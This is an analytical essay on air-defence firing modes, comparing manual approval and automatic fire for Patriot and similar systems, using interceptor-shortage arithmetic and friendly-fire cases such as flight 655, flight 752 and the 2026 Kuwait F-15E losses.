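Ukraine reportedly fires one missile at each target, and may or may not fire a second after a miss. The table compares all three methods for a battery with 16 interceptors, against 8 threats and against 16.

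| Method | Interceptors used on 8 threats | Leakers out of 8 | Leakers out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at once | 16 | 0.7 | 8.7 |
| One, then another after a miss | 10.4 | 0.7 | 4.8 |
| One only | 8 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

Against 16 threats, firing one missile at each does as well as shoot-look-shoot, because either way the battery fires all 16 missiles at targets that are still flying. Against 8 threats, single shots let through more than three times as many as the other methods but leave 8 missiles for later raids. When missiles are short, single shots therefore make sense in a heavy raid, but in a light one they put people on the ground at greater risk to protect a later target.

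Firing a second interceptor only after the first has missed uses fewer interceptors but takes more time. Suppose the decision window is 60 seconds, the interceptor takes 20 seconds to reach its target and the computer needs 5 more to assess the result. A computer that decides in 2 seconds can fire, detect a miss at 27 seconds and fire again at 29. It could fire at 12 threats in turn and still launch its last follow-up shot by about 51 seconds, if the radar could guide that many interceptors.

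An operator who takes 15 seconds per decision can also manage this against a single threat. He fires at 15 seconds, sees a miss at 40 and fires again at 55. With two threats, he fires at the second at 30 seconds and sees the result at 55. If that shot misses, he can't fire again until 70 seconds, which is ten seconds too late.

With four threats, the operator's first round of approvals takes the whole minute. He has to fire two missiles at each threat from the start to give each a 91% chance of interception, which uses 8 missiles. The computer would get the same result with 5.2 on average. Slow approval therefore uses nearly three extra missiles, even though the operator is there partly to save them. Approving any follow-up shot in advance would avoid most of this waste.

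An operator can also save missiles by refusing poor targets. Each real threat he engages with a pair uses 0.7 more missiles than necessary, while each decoy or cheap drone he refuses saves the 1.3 that the computer would have fired at it. On these figures, manual approval saves missiles if he refuses more than about one poor target for every two real threats he engages. In Ukraine, where Russia mixes a few dozen missiles with hundreds of drones and decoys, a Patriot operator could easily do that. He would have far fewer chances in a volley made up almost entirely of ballistic missiles. Refusals also take time, so a crew that spends the whole window rejecting decoys will save many missiles but let real threats through.

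NV's *Patriot batteries struggle to down Russian ballistic missiles without U.S. alerts* (2026) reports an interview in which the aviation expert Valerii Romanenko argued that delays in American satellite warnings of missile launches force Ukraine to fire more Patriot interceptors at each ballistic missile. That fits the arithmetic, since a late warning removes the time for a second look, but it is his opinion and not a measurement.

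The 91% is also optimistic because it assumes the two shots are independent. Suppose half of all misses happen because the target makes a manoeuvre no interceptor can follow. A second missile would also miss in those cases, so the chance of success would fall from 91% to about 82% for both methods. Firing a pair would still use 2 missiles, and shoot-look-shoot would still use 1.3 on average.

In the Jordan raid of 9 September, crews fired more than 60 interceptors at 20 missiles, an average of at least three each. If each shot had a 70% chance of success, firing one at a time, up to three per target, would have used about 28. Nobody has published the mode or doctrine the crews used, and they may have had no time to wait for the result of each shot. They may also have judged that protecting the aircraft and people at the base justified the extra missiles. Militarnyi estimates that the interceptors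 cost at least $240 million.

### The story of the unattended Patriots

In March 2026 Russian news sites reported that Patriot crews in the Middle East were leaving the system in automatic mode and taking cover during attacks. Life.ru's *Расчёты Patriot на время боя уходят в укрытия и бросают позиции* cites the Telegram channel "Voenny obozrevatel" (Military Observer).

The claim became firmer as it spread. Rambler's *Расчеты ЗРК Patriot на время боя уходят в укрытия* reports only that the crews' absence "may explain" the heavy use of missiles. It credits the detail that a battery could fire all 24 of its interceptors at a single target to the channel, and attributes to Raytheon, Patriot's maker, only the point that automatic fire is critical against fast targets. But 72news.ru, citing the newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, reports that Raytheon's representatives said the computer may fire all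 24 at one target.

None of the three reports identifies a battery, a crew member or a date. The only footage Life.ru describes shows a Patriot firing several interceptors at missiles heading for a port in the Emirates and missing, then firing two more, which also missed. That looks more like a normal engagement than a battery firing everything it had. The US Army also calls Patriot's control cabin a "shelter", so the claim that crews went to a bunker could be a mistranslation, though this is only a guess. The story of crews abandoning their consoles remains unconfirmed.

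A Ukrainian officer told The Times that Gulf states had fired as many as eight Patriot missiles at a single target, according to *Ukrainians are shocked by way 8 Patriot missiles are launched*. He also complained that the Americans and their allies had used a $6 million ship-launched missile on a $70,000 Shahed. The account does not mention firing modes.

Ihnat said in October that Patriot can launch many missiles in automatic mode, and that inexperienced crews in the Middle East had in some cases fired everything on a launcher at one drone or ballistic missile, according to tv3.lt's *Ukraina apie JAV ir sąjungininkų kovą prieš Iraną*. As a named official whose service operates Patriot, he is a far better source than an anonymous channel. But he was speaking about other countries' crews, and Ukraine had a strong interest in showing that its allies had wasted missiles that Ukraine needed badly.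 The reports that carry his account cite no public confirmation from Gulf or American officials.

Even if eight missiles were fired at one target, automatic mode may not be the reason. Two batteries would also launch eight if each fired a pair, saw no result and fired another pair. Ihnat was more careful on this point in Soha's *Quan chức Ukraine*, saying that the number of missiles depends on the settings and the tactical situation. Stupak described an automatic mode that fired two.

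Whatever the cause, firing eight missiles at one threat is a poor use of a scarce weapon. If each missile has a 70% chance of success, the last six raise the chance of stopping the threat from 91% to almost 100%. Those six, fired in pairs at three other threats, would stop 2.7 of them on average.

### How many interceptors are left

By mid-April 2026, seven weeks into the war with Iran, the United States had used nearly half of its Patriot interceptors and at least half of its THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at higher altitudes. Cohen and Bertrand of CNN based these figures on experts and people familiar with internal Pentagon assessments. Other Pentagon estimates published that month put the number of Patriots used above 1,200, according to Crissy.

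The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated in July that between 759 and 827 Patriot interceptors remained, about a third of the prewar stock (Stars and Stripes, 2026). The Pentagon has not publicly confirmed the CSIS figures (Army Times, 2026), but they agree well with the April ones. If 1,200 missiles were nearly half of the stock, the United States started with about 2,400. Having about 800 left in late July would mean it had used roughly another 400 since April, ignoring new deliveries.

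The THAAD figures agree less well. CSIS estimated that 234 to 278 of 452 interceptors remained, so the United States had used 38% to 48% of them by July. CNN's sources had already put the share used at half or more in April.

*Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, a CSIS analysis by Park, estimates that Patriot and THAAD stocks will take three years or more to return to prewar levels. The Pentagon signed agreements at the end of August to triple production of the newest Patriot interceptor over seven years, according to Militarnyi.

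Ukraine is in a worse position. Washington has approved the sale of 500 PAC-3 interceptors to Kyiv for $2.1 billion, but deliveries will come only after 2030 (Mukhina, 2026, *Why Ukraine's new Patriot deal won't solve its biggest air defense problem*). Zelensky has said that Ukraine receives only 12 Patriot missiles a month, according to Soha. If each had a 70% chance of interception and none were wasted, a month's supply would stop about 8 ballistic missiles. Russia launched 27 on the night of 20 November.

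More deliveries would help only up to a point. Russia makes ballistic missiles about twice as fast as Lockheed Martin makes the interceptors used against them, according to *The US' PAC-3 Missile Is Too Costly and Produced Too Slowly* (Korshak, 2026). Suppose Ukraine received every interceptor the company made and Russia fired every missile it built. If each interceptor had a 70% chance of stopping its target, Ukraine could stop at most 35% of the missiles, or 23% if it fired two interceptors at each one.

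This shortage most likely explains why the defences stopped only three of 27 ballistic missiles in November. At a 70% hit rate, three interceptions take about four interceptors, so the batteries either fired very few or hit far less often than that. The Air Force does not say how many they fired. Faster approval would not have made much difference in either case, so the missiles that get through on a night like that are weak evidence against manual control.

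Interceptor shortages also affect decisions made above battery level. Crissy cites a New York Times report that President Trump set aside plans to escalate against Iran in July partly because a strong Iranian response could drain the remaining interceptors. Eran Ortal, a retired Israeli general, told Crissy that it was impossible to know whether this concern was decisive. The CSIS analysts expect smaller stocks to force the United States and its partners to "take more risks with interceptions".

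Rationing interceptors therefore shifts risk from one group of people to another. Holding one back tonight may let a missile or drone through, but may also stop one over another city next week. An operator cannot weigh that trade properly, because he does not know what Russia or Iran will launch next week or when more interceptors will arrive. A higher headquarters may know more about both, but asking it takes time.

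### Drone raids: many targets and one pilot each

Rationing Patriot missiles works only if cheaper defences stop the drones. Ukraine uses aircraft, jamming, gun crews on trucks and, increasingly, interceptor drones, which are small, fast aircraft that a pilot usually steers into the target over a video link. A pilot can normally fly only one at a time.

Approving targets is the easy part of defending against mass raids. The Insider's *Russian forces launch record 1,400 drones at Ukraine over 24 hours* reports that 753 drones entered Ukrainian airspace between 8 a.m. and 6.30 p.m. on 13 May. At that rate, about 72 an hour, one console could approve every shot with time to spare.

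Flying the interceptors takes much longer. If a pilot needs 10 minutes to launch, chase a drone, hit it and prepare the next interceptor (an invented figure), 72 drones an hour would keep 12 pilots fully occupied, or 24 if only half of the attempts succeed. Because interceptor drones have a short range and the attackers can choose their route, covering the country would take many times that number.

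So automation could help a great deal in a drone raid while leaving the decision to fire to people. If interceptors steered themselves through the last part of the chase and this cut the pilot's time from 10 minutes to 4, the same 24 pilots could make two and a half times as many attempts while still choosing the targets.

Jet-powered drones make this more urgent. *Russia to Double Jet Drone Strikes to 50%* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrsky, said in June that Russia planned to raise their share of its drone strikes from a quarter to half. It also reports that Ukraine was preparing for models that fly at 500 km/h. At that speed, the time to decide falls from 15 minutes to about 5, even if radar detects the drone at the horizon. A pilot would have one attempt at most, and only with an interceptor fast enough to catch the drone.

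| Night | Jet-powered drones stopped | Other drones stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November | 102 of 123 (83%) | 278 of 281 (99%) |
| 2 December | 34 of 52 (65%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The gap is large on both nights, although the December counts are small and preliminary, and the second column includes decoys, which may be easier to stop. The defenders may have decided too slowly, chased too slowly or lacked suitable weapons. The figures do not separate these causes, but the slow drones came on the same nights and faced the same crews, so tiredness or the size of the raids cannot be the whole explanation.

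They also do not measure what automation adds. The Air Force reports a single total for everything from fighter jets to jamming, without separating out the drones stopped by automated guns or self-guiding interceptors. Most public figures for such weapons come from the companies that make them. The developers of Sky Sentinel, a Ukrainian gun turret that finds, tracks and aims at drones by itself, said in 2025 that a prototype had shot down several Shaheds. Without the number of drones the turret fired at and missed, that claim gives no success rate. A useful test would count attempts as well as hits, and compare the same gun with and without automatic aiming.

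It would also have to count false engagements. Ukrainian aircraft hunt drones in the same airspace as the guns and the interceptors, often at night. Interceptor drones are cheap, and a commander might accept an automatic gun shooting down many friendly ones to protect a power station. Shooting down a crewed helicopter would be far worse, and a helicopter may look much like a drone on a small radar because it also flies low and slowly. An operator has minutes to decide on each slow drone, which is usually enough time to check that it isn't a helicopter.

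## Is manual control a real safeguard against faulty automation?

Manual control guards against faulty automation mainly when the operator has time to check the target independently. With minutes to spare, an operator can radio to ask whether a helicopter is nearby, or look at the object through a camera. Against a missile, the operator usually has only a symbol, a label and a countdown, and approving the shot may amount to accepting the computer's output a few seconds later.

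### What a second check has to do

Safety engineers build protection in layers so that one layer catches another's errors. A crew can serve as a layer behind the computer only if it catches the errors the computer makes, uses evidence the computer has not already used, and finishes before the decision window closes. An operator with a camera who needs 40 seconds does not help when the window is 19 seconds, nor does a fast operator who only repeats the computer's label.

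Take one friendly aircraft flying through a battery's area. In automatic mode, the battery fires at it only if the computer labels it wrongly and the crew then fails to veto the shot:

chance of a wrong shot (automatic) = machine's error rate × (1 − veto rate)

In semi-automatic mode, the crew has to approve the wrong label. But it can also make a mistake of its own, for instance by relabelling a friendly aircraft as hostile and firing at it:

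chance of a wrong shot (semi-automatic) = machine's error rate × (1 − refusal rate) + crew's own error rate

Suppose, using invented figures, that the computer mislabels one friendly aircraft in 1,000. The crew vetoes half of the resulting shots in automatic mode, and refuses nine in ten when it has to approve each one. Automatic mode then produces five wrong shots per 10,000 friendly aircraft. Semi-automatic mode produces one, plus any caused by the crew's own mistakes. It is safer for aircrews as long as those mistakes add fewer than four wrong shots per 10,000. Such mistakes account for some of the worst disasters in air defence.

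The refusal rate should normally be higher than the veto rate, because an operator who does nothing in semi-automatic mode has refused. Under overload, though, this kind of refusal involves no judgement. An operator with time for only four of 20 tracks blocks 80% of the wrong shots and 80% of the right ones by never reaching them. Switching the battery off would block every shot, right or wrong. The crew's judgement protects people only if it stops a larger share of the wrong shots than of the right ones.

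Official policy does not test whether crews catch the automation's errors. American rules have long required "positive human control" of air defence weapons, but Hawley complains that nobody has clearly defined the term. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station", so a crew could meet it while approving every wrong label.

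### Two checks on one screen

If the computer wrongly labels one friendly aircraft in 1,000 and the crew misjudges one aircraft in ten, multiplying the two rates gives one friendly aircraft fired on in every 10,000. That holds only if the crew is no more likely to be wrong when the computer is wrong. On Patriot the crew probably is more likely to be wrong then, because it reads the computer's label, which is based on the same radar and IFF reply that the crew would use to check it.

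Reliability engineers call a fault that defeats two layers at once a common-cause failure. Suppose 60% of wrong labels come from causes that also mislead the operator, such as a false radar track or a silent transponder, and he catches 90% of the rest. He then stops 36% of the wrong shots, instead of the 90% he would stop if none of those causes misled him. A second, equally good operator at the same screen would raise that only to about 40%. A separate source of information for the first operator would help far more.

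Identification was a common cause of this kind in 2003. A failed transponder lowers the aircraft's score in the computer and also deprives the operator of his best reason to doubt the result. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 identification had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and that it was puzzled why nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

Poor training and maintenance can weaken both layers too. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, recounts how the US Navy shot down one of its own F/A-18s in an incident involving the cruiser Gettysburg. A command investigation blamed, among other things, a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Failed equipment makes errors in the tactical picture more likely and leaves the crew with less information to check it against.

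Time pressure makes all of this worse. The table assumes that one operator divides a minute equally among all the tracks on his screen, and that his chance of spotting a wrong label rises with the time he spends on each track, following the same kind of curve as in the earlier speed–accuracy example. Given unlimited time, an operator who sees only the computer's data would catch 40% of wrong labels, and one with independent evidence would catch 90%.

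| Tracks in the minute | Seconds for each | Wrong labels caught, computer's data only | Wrong labels caught, own evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 38% | 86% |
| 12 | 5 | 25% | 57% |
| 20 | 3 | 18% | 41% |
| 60 | 1 | 7% | 16% |

Independent evidence more than doubles the share of wrong labels an operator catches at every speed. But at one second per track, even an operator with that evidence misses five wrong labels in six. These figures are invented, and the curve is a guess. An operator who looked only at the odd tracks would do better than one who divided his time equally, but he would have to know which tracks were odd, and a wrong label often looks ordinary.

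Hawley notes that a person can abort a Patriot missile in flight, which gives crews another chance to catch a mistake without using up any of the decision window. If the interceptor flies for 30 seconds, the crew gains most of that time to study the target, though mistakenly aborting a lone shot wastes an interceptor and may let the target through. This could help with a single strange track on a quiet night, but nobody could review 20 interceptors in the air at once. In the F/A-18 case, the board of inquiry thought the director should have used the abort option, but he did not.

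Hawley doubts that training can bring the veto rate close to 100%. He describes current systems as being in a "dangerous middle ground", where the automation still needs a person to step in at certain critical moments, which people do badly. He classes the 2003 shootings as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that a system's design makes inevitable. Hawley also mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in the 1991 war, caused by classification errors in automatic mode. These errors did not lead to a shootdown, so the Army left the war trusting the system more.

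### How many extra missiles is a saved aircraft worth?

A commander choosing between modes has to compare the aircraft that manual control saves with the missiles it lets through. Manual control pays when

false engagements prevented × cost of each > extra leakers × cost of each

Dividing by the number of missiles gives the largest extra share that manual control can let through and still be worth having:

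break-even = (false engagements prevented ÷ missiles attacking) × (cost of a false engagement ÷ cost of a leaker)

According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot fired at two friendly aircraft and engaged nine ballistic missiles in 2003. If manual control would have saved both aircraft, and firing on a friendly aircraft is as harmful as letting a missile through, manual control would have broken even if crews approving each shot had let through two more of the nine missiles, or 22 percentage points more.

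That standard would have been easy to meet, because with nine missiles in 30 days an operator would seldom have had to hurry. The crew that shot down the Tornado had under 10 seconds and might have approved the shot anyway. If approval would therefore have saved only the F/A-18, manual control would break even by letting through one more missile in nine, or 11 percentage points, and would probably still have been worthwhile. On the evidence of that war, the critics of automatic fire had the better case. A complete withdrawal of permission to fire does much worse on the same test. Had that order been in force from the first day and blocked every shot, it would have saved two aircraft but let through all nine missiles.

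In 2003 Patriot hit two aircraft in 41,000 sorties. At that rate, in heavy raids with 100 missiles and 500 friendly flights each, automatic fire would be expected to hit one friendly aircraft in about 40 raids. Those raids would include 4,000 missiles, so to break even, manual control would have to let through no more than about one extra missile in 4,000. The lone operator in the earlier 20-missile example let through 80%.

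With the same crew and computer, the break-even falls by a factor of about 900 because there are 11 times as many missiles and 1/82 as many friendly flights.

This result depends on several assumptions, and the most doubtful is that the error rate per flight stays the same. A heavy raid brings debris, jamming and damaged aircraft returning with broken transponders. If each flight were 100 times more likely to be fired on by mistake than in 2003, automatic fire would hit between two and three of the 500 aircraft, and manual control could allow two or three extra leakers before doing worse overall. The table includes that case, as well as cases where one kind of error is weighted ten times as heavily as the other.

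| Situation | Break-even at equal cost | If a false engagement costs ten times as much | If a leaker costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 22 points | any number of leakers | 2.2 points |
| 100 missiles, 500 flights | 0.02 points | 0.2 points | 0.002 points |
| The same, with 100 times the error rate | 2.4 points | 24 points | 0.2 points |

In the heavy raid, even the entry most favourable to manual control is well below the 80 points that an overloaded lone operator loses. But for a crew that falls only slightly behind and loses five missiles in 100, manual control could be better or worse than automation.

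False engagements may also not scale with friendly flights. The shot that killed the F/A-18 pilot began with a false ballistic missile track. Perhaps such tracks become more common as more radars and jammers transmit, or as crews expect more missiles. If false engagements rise in step with real ones, at two for every nine, the break-even stays at 22 points however large the raid. For 100 missiles, that would mean losing 22 of the 500 aircraft, which seems far too many, so the truth is presumably nearer the low figure. But the two methods differ by a factor of 900, and public data cannot settle which is closer.

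Two shootdowns are also a very small sample. A count of two is consistent with a long-run average anywhere from a quarter of a shootdown to seven per campaign. For a war like that of 2003, this range puts the break-even somewhere between 3 and 80 points.

The rule also assumes that manual control prevents every false engagement and causes none. At the 2003 rate, the computer and its crews hit one friendly flight in about 20,500. If a crew approving shots by hand made a fatal mistake once in 10,000 flights, it would endanger aircrews more than automatic mode did, as well as letting missiles through. Such mistakes must be rare, but nobody has measured how often crews make them.

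As before, the extra leakers count only if the battery had the interceptors to stop them.

Counting deaths gives no stable ratio between the harm of a leaker and the harm of a lost aircraft. The two shootdowns in 2003 killed three people. A single drone killed six soldiers at Port Shuaiba, while many missiles that get through hit nobody. In 2003, the fear of chemical warheads made a leaker look much worse than it turned out to be, and the Defense Science Board notes that this fear led the coalition to aim for high-altitude interceptions. A commander who thought a leaker was ten times as bad as a lost aircraft would have had a break-even of 2.2 points, less than one missile in nine, and could reasonably have chosen automatic fire.

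The ratio shifts the other way if the wrong shot hits an airliner. If that shot kills 176 people and the average leaker kills six, a false engagement kills about 29 times as many people as a leaker. In the heavy raid with the 2003 error rate, the break-even rises to 0.7 points. That is still less than one missile in 100, though a battery near a busy airport is unlikely to have the same error rate as one watching military corridors.

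### What Petrov had that a missile crew lacks

The best argument for a sceptical operator comes from nuclear early warning. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, and investigators later traced it to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

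In interviews years later, Petrov said he had expected an American first strike to use hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew that the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. The ground radars, which detect missiles in a different way, then detected none. None of this information came from the computer that raised the alarm, so its fault could not mislead him on these points.

Petrov also had several minutes to spend on a single question, because a missile from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive. With the same doubts but only a Patriot operator's 80 seconds, he would have had to decide before he could get data from a second radar. His job was to report an attack, not to launch a response. Historians disagree about how close the episode came to causing a war, since officers above him would also have had to believe the alarm.

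Petrov later said he had been far from certain that the alarm was false. His strongest reason for doubting it was his belief that nobody starts a war with five missiles. This kind of reasoning works only when a false alarm looks different from the enemy's usual attacks. In 2003 Iraq normally fired missiles a few at a time, so the false track that led to the F/A-18's destruction looked like a typical attack. A false track is even harder to doubt in a saturation raid, because one more missile among 50 real ones is entirely believable.

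The same reasoning can lead an operator to dismiss a true warning. Stark's tactical action officer relied on past behaviour when he expected the Mirage to fly by. Petrov became famous because the machine was wrong, but if it had been right, his explanation would have sounded much like that of a crew that missed an attack.

Still, Petrov's case meets all the conditions of a useful safeguard. He was looking for the kind of fault that had occurred, had evidence from other sources, and had minutes to weigh it. The crews in the most similar position today are probably those watching slow drones, or checking a lone unexplained track with a camera or a second radar.

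### Wrong shots that people made

Nobody can calculate a human error rate from the disasters, because successful vetoes leave no wreckage and seldom become public. The disasters do show how crews add errors of their own, including in cases where the machine's data would have supported holding fire.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes, in the middle of a gun battle with Iranian boats, fired two missiles at Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew thought the Airbus was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship, but the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded it climbing and transmitting a civilian code. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread its data. The design was partly to blame, because the large displays in the combat centre did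 not show altitude and the captain had to rely on what others called out. But the crew, not the computer, had misidentified the airliner as an F-14.

#### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

The shootdown of 8 January 2020 is more complicated because it combined a faulty radar picture with a human decision. Hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq. Its air defences were on high alert for retaliation, but the authorities left the airspace open. At about 6.12 a.m. a Boeing 737 took off from Tehran's international airport for Kyiv, roughly an hour late. Iran's Revolutionary Guards hit it with missiles from a Tor-M1, a short-range system that carries its radar and launcher on one vehicle, and all 176 people aboard died. Iran blamed a technical fault for three days before admitting what had happened.

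Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau said in its final report, published in March 2021, that the Tor unit's crew had not realigned the system with north after changing position. Every bearing on its screen was therefore wrong by a little over 100 degrees. The airliner was south-east of the unit, climbing away from the airport, but the screen showed it to the south-west, as if it were flying in towards the capital.

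The operator tried to report the target to his coordination centre, but the message never got through. Under the procedure, he was not permitted to fire without an answer. He decided that the object was a threat and launched a missile less than a minute after detecting it, then a second about 30 seconds later. The bureau described a chain of failures and concluded that the airliner would have survived if any one of them had been avoided.

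Four protections failed in that minute. Controllers had cleared the departure with the military, but the crew saw the aircraft in the wrong place. Realignment would have corrected the error. A working radio link would have let someone with a wider view refuse permission to fire. The operator then broke the rule against firing without a reply. A person under pressure can break a rule, but an interlock that released a missile only on the centre's signal would have spared the airliner. With the link down, however, the same interlock would have left the unit unable to stop a real cruise missile.

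The misalignment explains only part of the mistake. It falsified the aircraft's bearing and direction of flight, but not its speed or height, which both pointed away from a cruise missile. When the first missile struck, the 737 was flying at about 275 knots, or 8.5 km a minute, roughly half the speed of the cruise missile in the earlier table. It was well over a kilometre above the ground and climbing, while a cruise missile normally stays low. An operator with a few minutes might have noticed this. The Revolutionary Guards' aerospace commander said that the operator had 10 seconds to decide, though the bureau's timeline suggests he had somewhat more.

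A Canadian government forensic team reported in June 2021 that it had found no evidence that anyone planned the attack in advance. It held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible for the conditions that made the attack possible, including the decision to keep the airspace open. Canada's Transportation Safety Board objected that the Iranian report described the sequence of events without explaining why the errors occurred. The evidence for the misalignment and the lost message comes largely from Iran's own account. Its investigators worked for the state whose forces had fired, and nobody outside Iran has been able to question the crew or examine the vehicle.

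If the Iranian version is accurate, the system was under manual control with every formal safeguard in place. A person had to decide to fire, a higher headquarters had to agree, and the default was to hold fire, but the crew's error was large enough to defeat all of these safeguards.

#### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The most recent case may involve even less automation. At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced the same day that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). All six crew members ejected and survived.

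Within days, people familiar with the matter were blaming at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter for shooting down the three US F-15Es, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. The phrase "air defences" had suggested a ground battery, and a Patriot would have made the case similar to the friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003. The Wall Street Journal had the same account of the F/A-18 from three people familiar with initial reports. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* could not confirm it independently but thought it fitted the damage to one of the aircraft. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* adds that a single pilot may have fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace.

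If that is right, a human pilot decided to fire three times. He was closer to his targets than any Patriot operator, and in principle he could have flown nearer to look. Both aircraft types carry IFF equipment, and The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) calls the pilot's failure to identify the F-15Es before firing the most important missing piece. A drone raid was a reason to expect hostile tracks, as the alert was in Tehran, but an F-15E is far bigger and faster than a Shahed.

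No official finding has confirmed any of this. CENTCOM declined to comment on the F/A-18 because the investigation was still under way. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reports that the investigation was still open in late September and that the public record did not fully explain the misidentification. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, cites CENTCOM in attributing the three losses to friendly fire, but names neither a weapon nor a cause. It lists one other F-15E destroyed in the campaign, over Iran, so friendly fire accounts for three of the four.

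It is too early to blame the pilot alone. A ground controller may have sent him after tracks that a computer had labelled hostile, or the F-15Es' transponders may have been off or set to the wrong codes. In either case he would have acted on someone else's error, much as a Patriot operator does. If he found the aircraft himself, had a working IFF set and fired anyway, the Kuwait shootdowns were, like that of flight 655, a human mistake that distrust of automation would not have prevented.

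## Limiting automation without disabling the defence

Crews and commanders can limit what the computer may fire at, where and for how long, or let one approval cover several targets. These options fall between fully automatic fire and a person approving every shot.

The table compares the average results of these options in an invented raid. Twenty tracks appear together, each with a 60-second window. Twelve are ballistic missiles, four are cruise missiles, and four are friendly aircraft that the computer has mistaken for cruise missiles. One operator checks the tracks in random order, spends 15 seconds on each and always identifies it correctly. The battery has plenty of interceptors and hits whatever it fires at.

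| Who decides | Leakers, out of 16 | Friendly aircraft hit, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator approves every shot | 12.8 | 0 |
| Computer fires unless the operator vetoes | 0 | 3.2 |
| Computer fires at ballistic missiles, operator approves the rest | 2 | 0 |
| Computer fires everywhere except in a corridor for friendly aircraft, where the operator approves | 0 | 1 |
| Operator approves the ballistic missiles as a group, then the rest one by one | 2.5 | 0 |

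The corridor row assumes that one cruise missile and three of the four aircraft are inside the corridor. All three mixed arrangements do much better than either extreme, but each depends on something that could fail in a real raid.

### Automatic fire against ballistic missiles only

Ballistic missiles fall steeply and move much faster than aircraft, so they should be easier for a computer to recognise than cruise missiles. Letting the computer fire at ballistic missiles leaves the operator with eight tracks to handle instead of 20. He gets to half of those eight, and two cruise missiles get through instead of almost 13 missiles of both kinds.

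The arrangement fails when the computer mistakes something else for a ballistic missile, as the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 showed. The operator is also less likely to veto a wrong shot than in ordinary automatic mode, because his job is now to watch the slower tracks.

A stricter version would let the computer fire only if a second sensor, such as another battery's radar or a launch-warning satellite, had also detected the missile. That would probably have prevented the 2003 shot, unless the same interference had affected both sensors. But if the attackers destroy the second sensor or cut the link to it, the battery returns to manual approval in the middle of a raid. Commanders would have to decide in advance whether the computer may then fire using only its own battery's radar.

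### Limits of area, height and time

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive on weapons that select their own targets, requires these weapons to finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If a weapon cannot do so, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Patriot crews can already set a different weapons control status for each block of airspace, so an area limit needs no new technology.

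A height limit protects aircraft by allowing automatic fire only above the altitudes where they fly. Suppose the floor is 15 km, higher than airliners and most military aircraft fly. A short-range ballistic missile that descends at 45 degrees and covers 62 km a minute passes through this floor about 20 seconds before impact. The interceptor has to reach the missile by then, which cuts the decision window from the 80 seconds calculated earlier to about 60. This would hardly affect the computer, but an operator approving each shot would have time for a fifth fewer approvals.

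The limit would have saved the F/A-18 only if it had also restricted what the interceptor's seeker could home in on. Low-flying cruise missiles and drones stay below the floor, so the crew would still have to deal with them by hand.

Time limits on automatic fire reduce false engagements because friendly aircraft are exposed to it for less time. If 500 friendly flights are spread evenly over a day, only about ten take off in any half-hour. In practice the reduction is smaller, since fighters take off to meet a raid and return while it is still going on. A time limit can also expire between two waves, leaving the crew without automatic protection it believes it still has. The system should warn the crew before the limit runs out and make it easy to extend.

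An enemy who learns where the computer may not fire will send weapons through that area. The drone that hit Tower 22 arrived alongside a returning American drone, and limiting automatic fire would not have made the attacking drone easier to notice.

### Corridors and better identification

Safe corridors and IFF let software recognise friendly aircraft before anyone has to decide whether to engage them. Better identification, unlike a change of firing mode, can reduce false engagements without letting more threats through.

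If working transponders remove three of the four friendly aircraft from the list in the example, automatic fire hits 0.8 friendly aircraft on average instead of 3.2. An operator who approves every shot gains very little, because he still has 17 tracks and time for only four, and about 12 missiles still get through. Spending on transponders therefore strengthens the case for automatic mode, because better identification makes automatic fire safer but does not make manual approval fast enough.

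The two safeguards also fail together more often than their separate failure rates suggest, because battle damage can cause both failures. If 5% of aircraft stray from the corridor, 2% have silent transponders, and the two problems are independent, one aircraft in 1,000 will have both. But if 1% of aircraft come back damaged, and half of those are silent and off course, at least five in 1,000 will have both.

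In a coalition, every partner also needs compatible equipment and current codes. NATO forces have moved from Mode 4 to the newer encrypted Mode 5, but it helps only if both the aircraft and the battery can use it. Airliners have only the civilian modes, which an enemy could imitate, so an automatic system cannot safely treat a civilian code as proof that an aircraft is friendly. The code can still be a reason to hold fire until a person has checked. Closing the airspace protects airliners better than these measures, as Iran's failure to close its own in 2020 showed, but it is expensive and hard to sustain in a long war.

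### Approving a raid instead of each shot

An operator can also approve a group of targets at once. In the example, he spends 15 seconds confirming that the 12 fast, steeply falling tracks are a missile volley, which leaves 45 seconds for three of the slower ones. Approving the 12 separately would take 165 seconds longer, and he has only 60 seconds in total.

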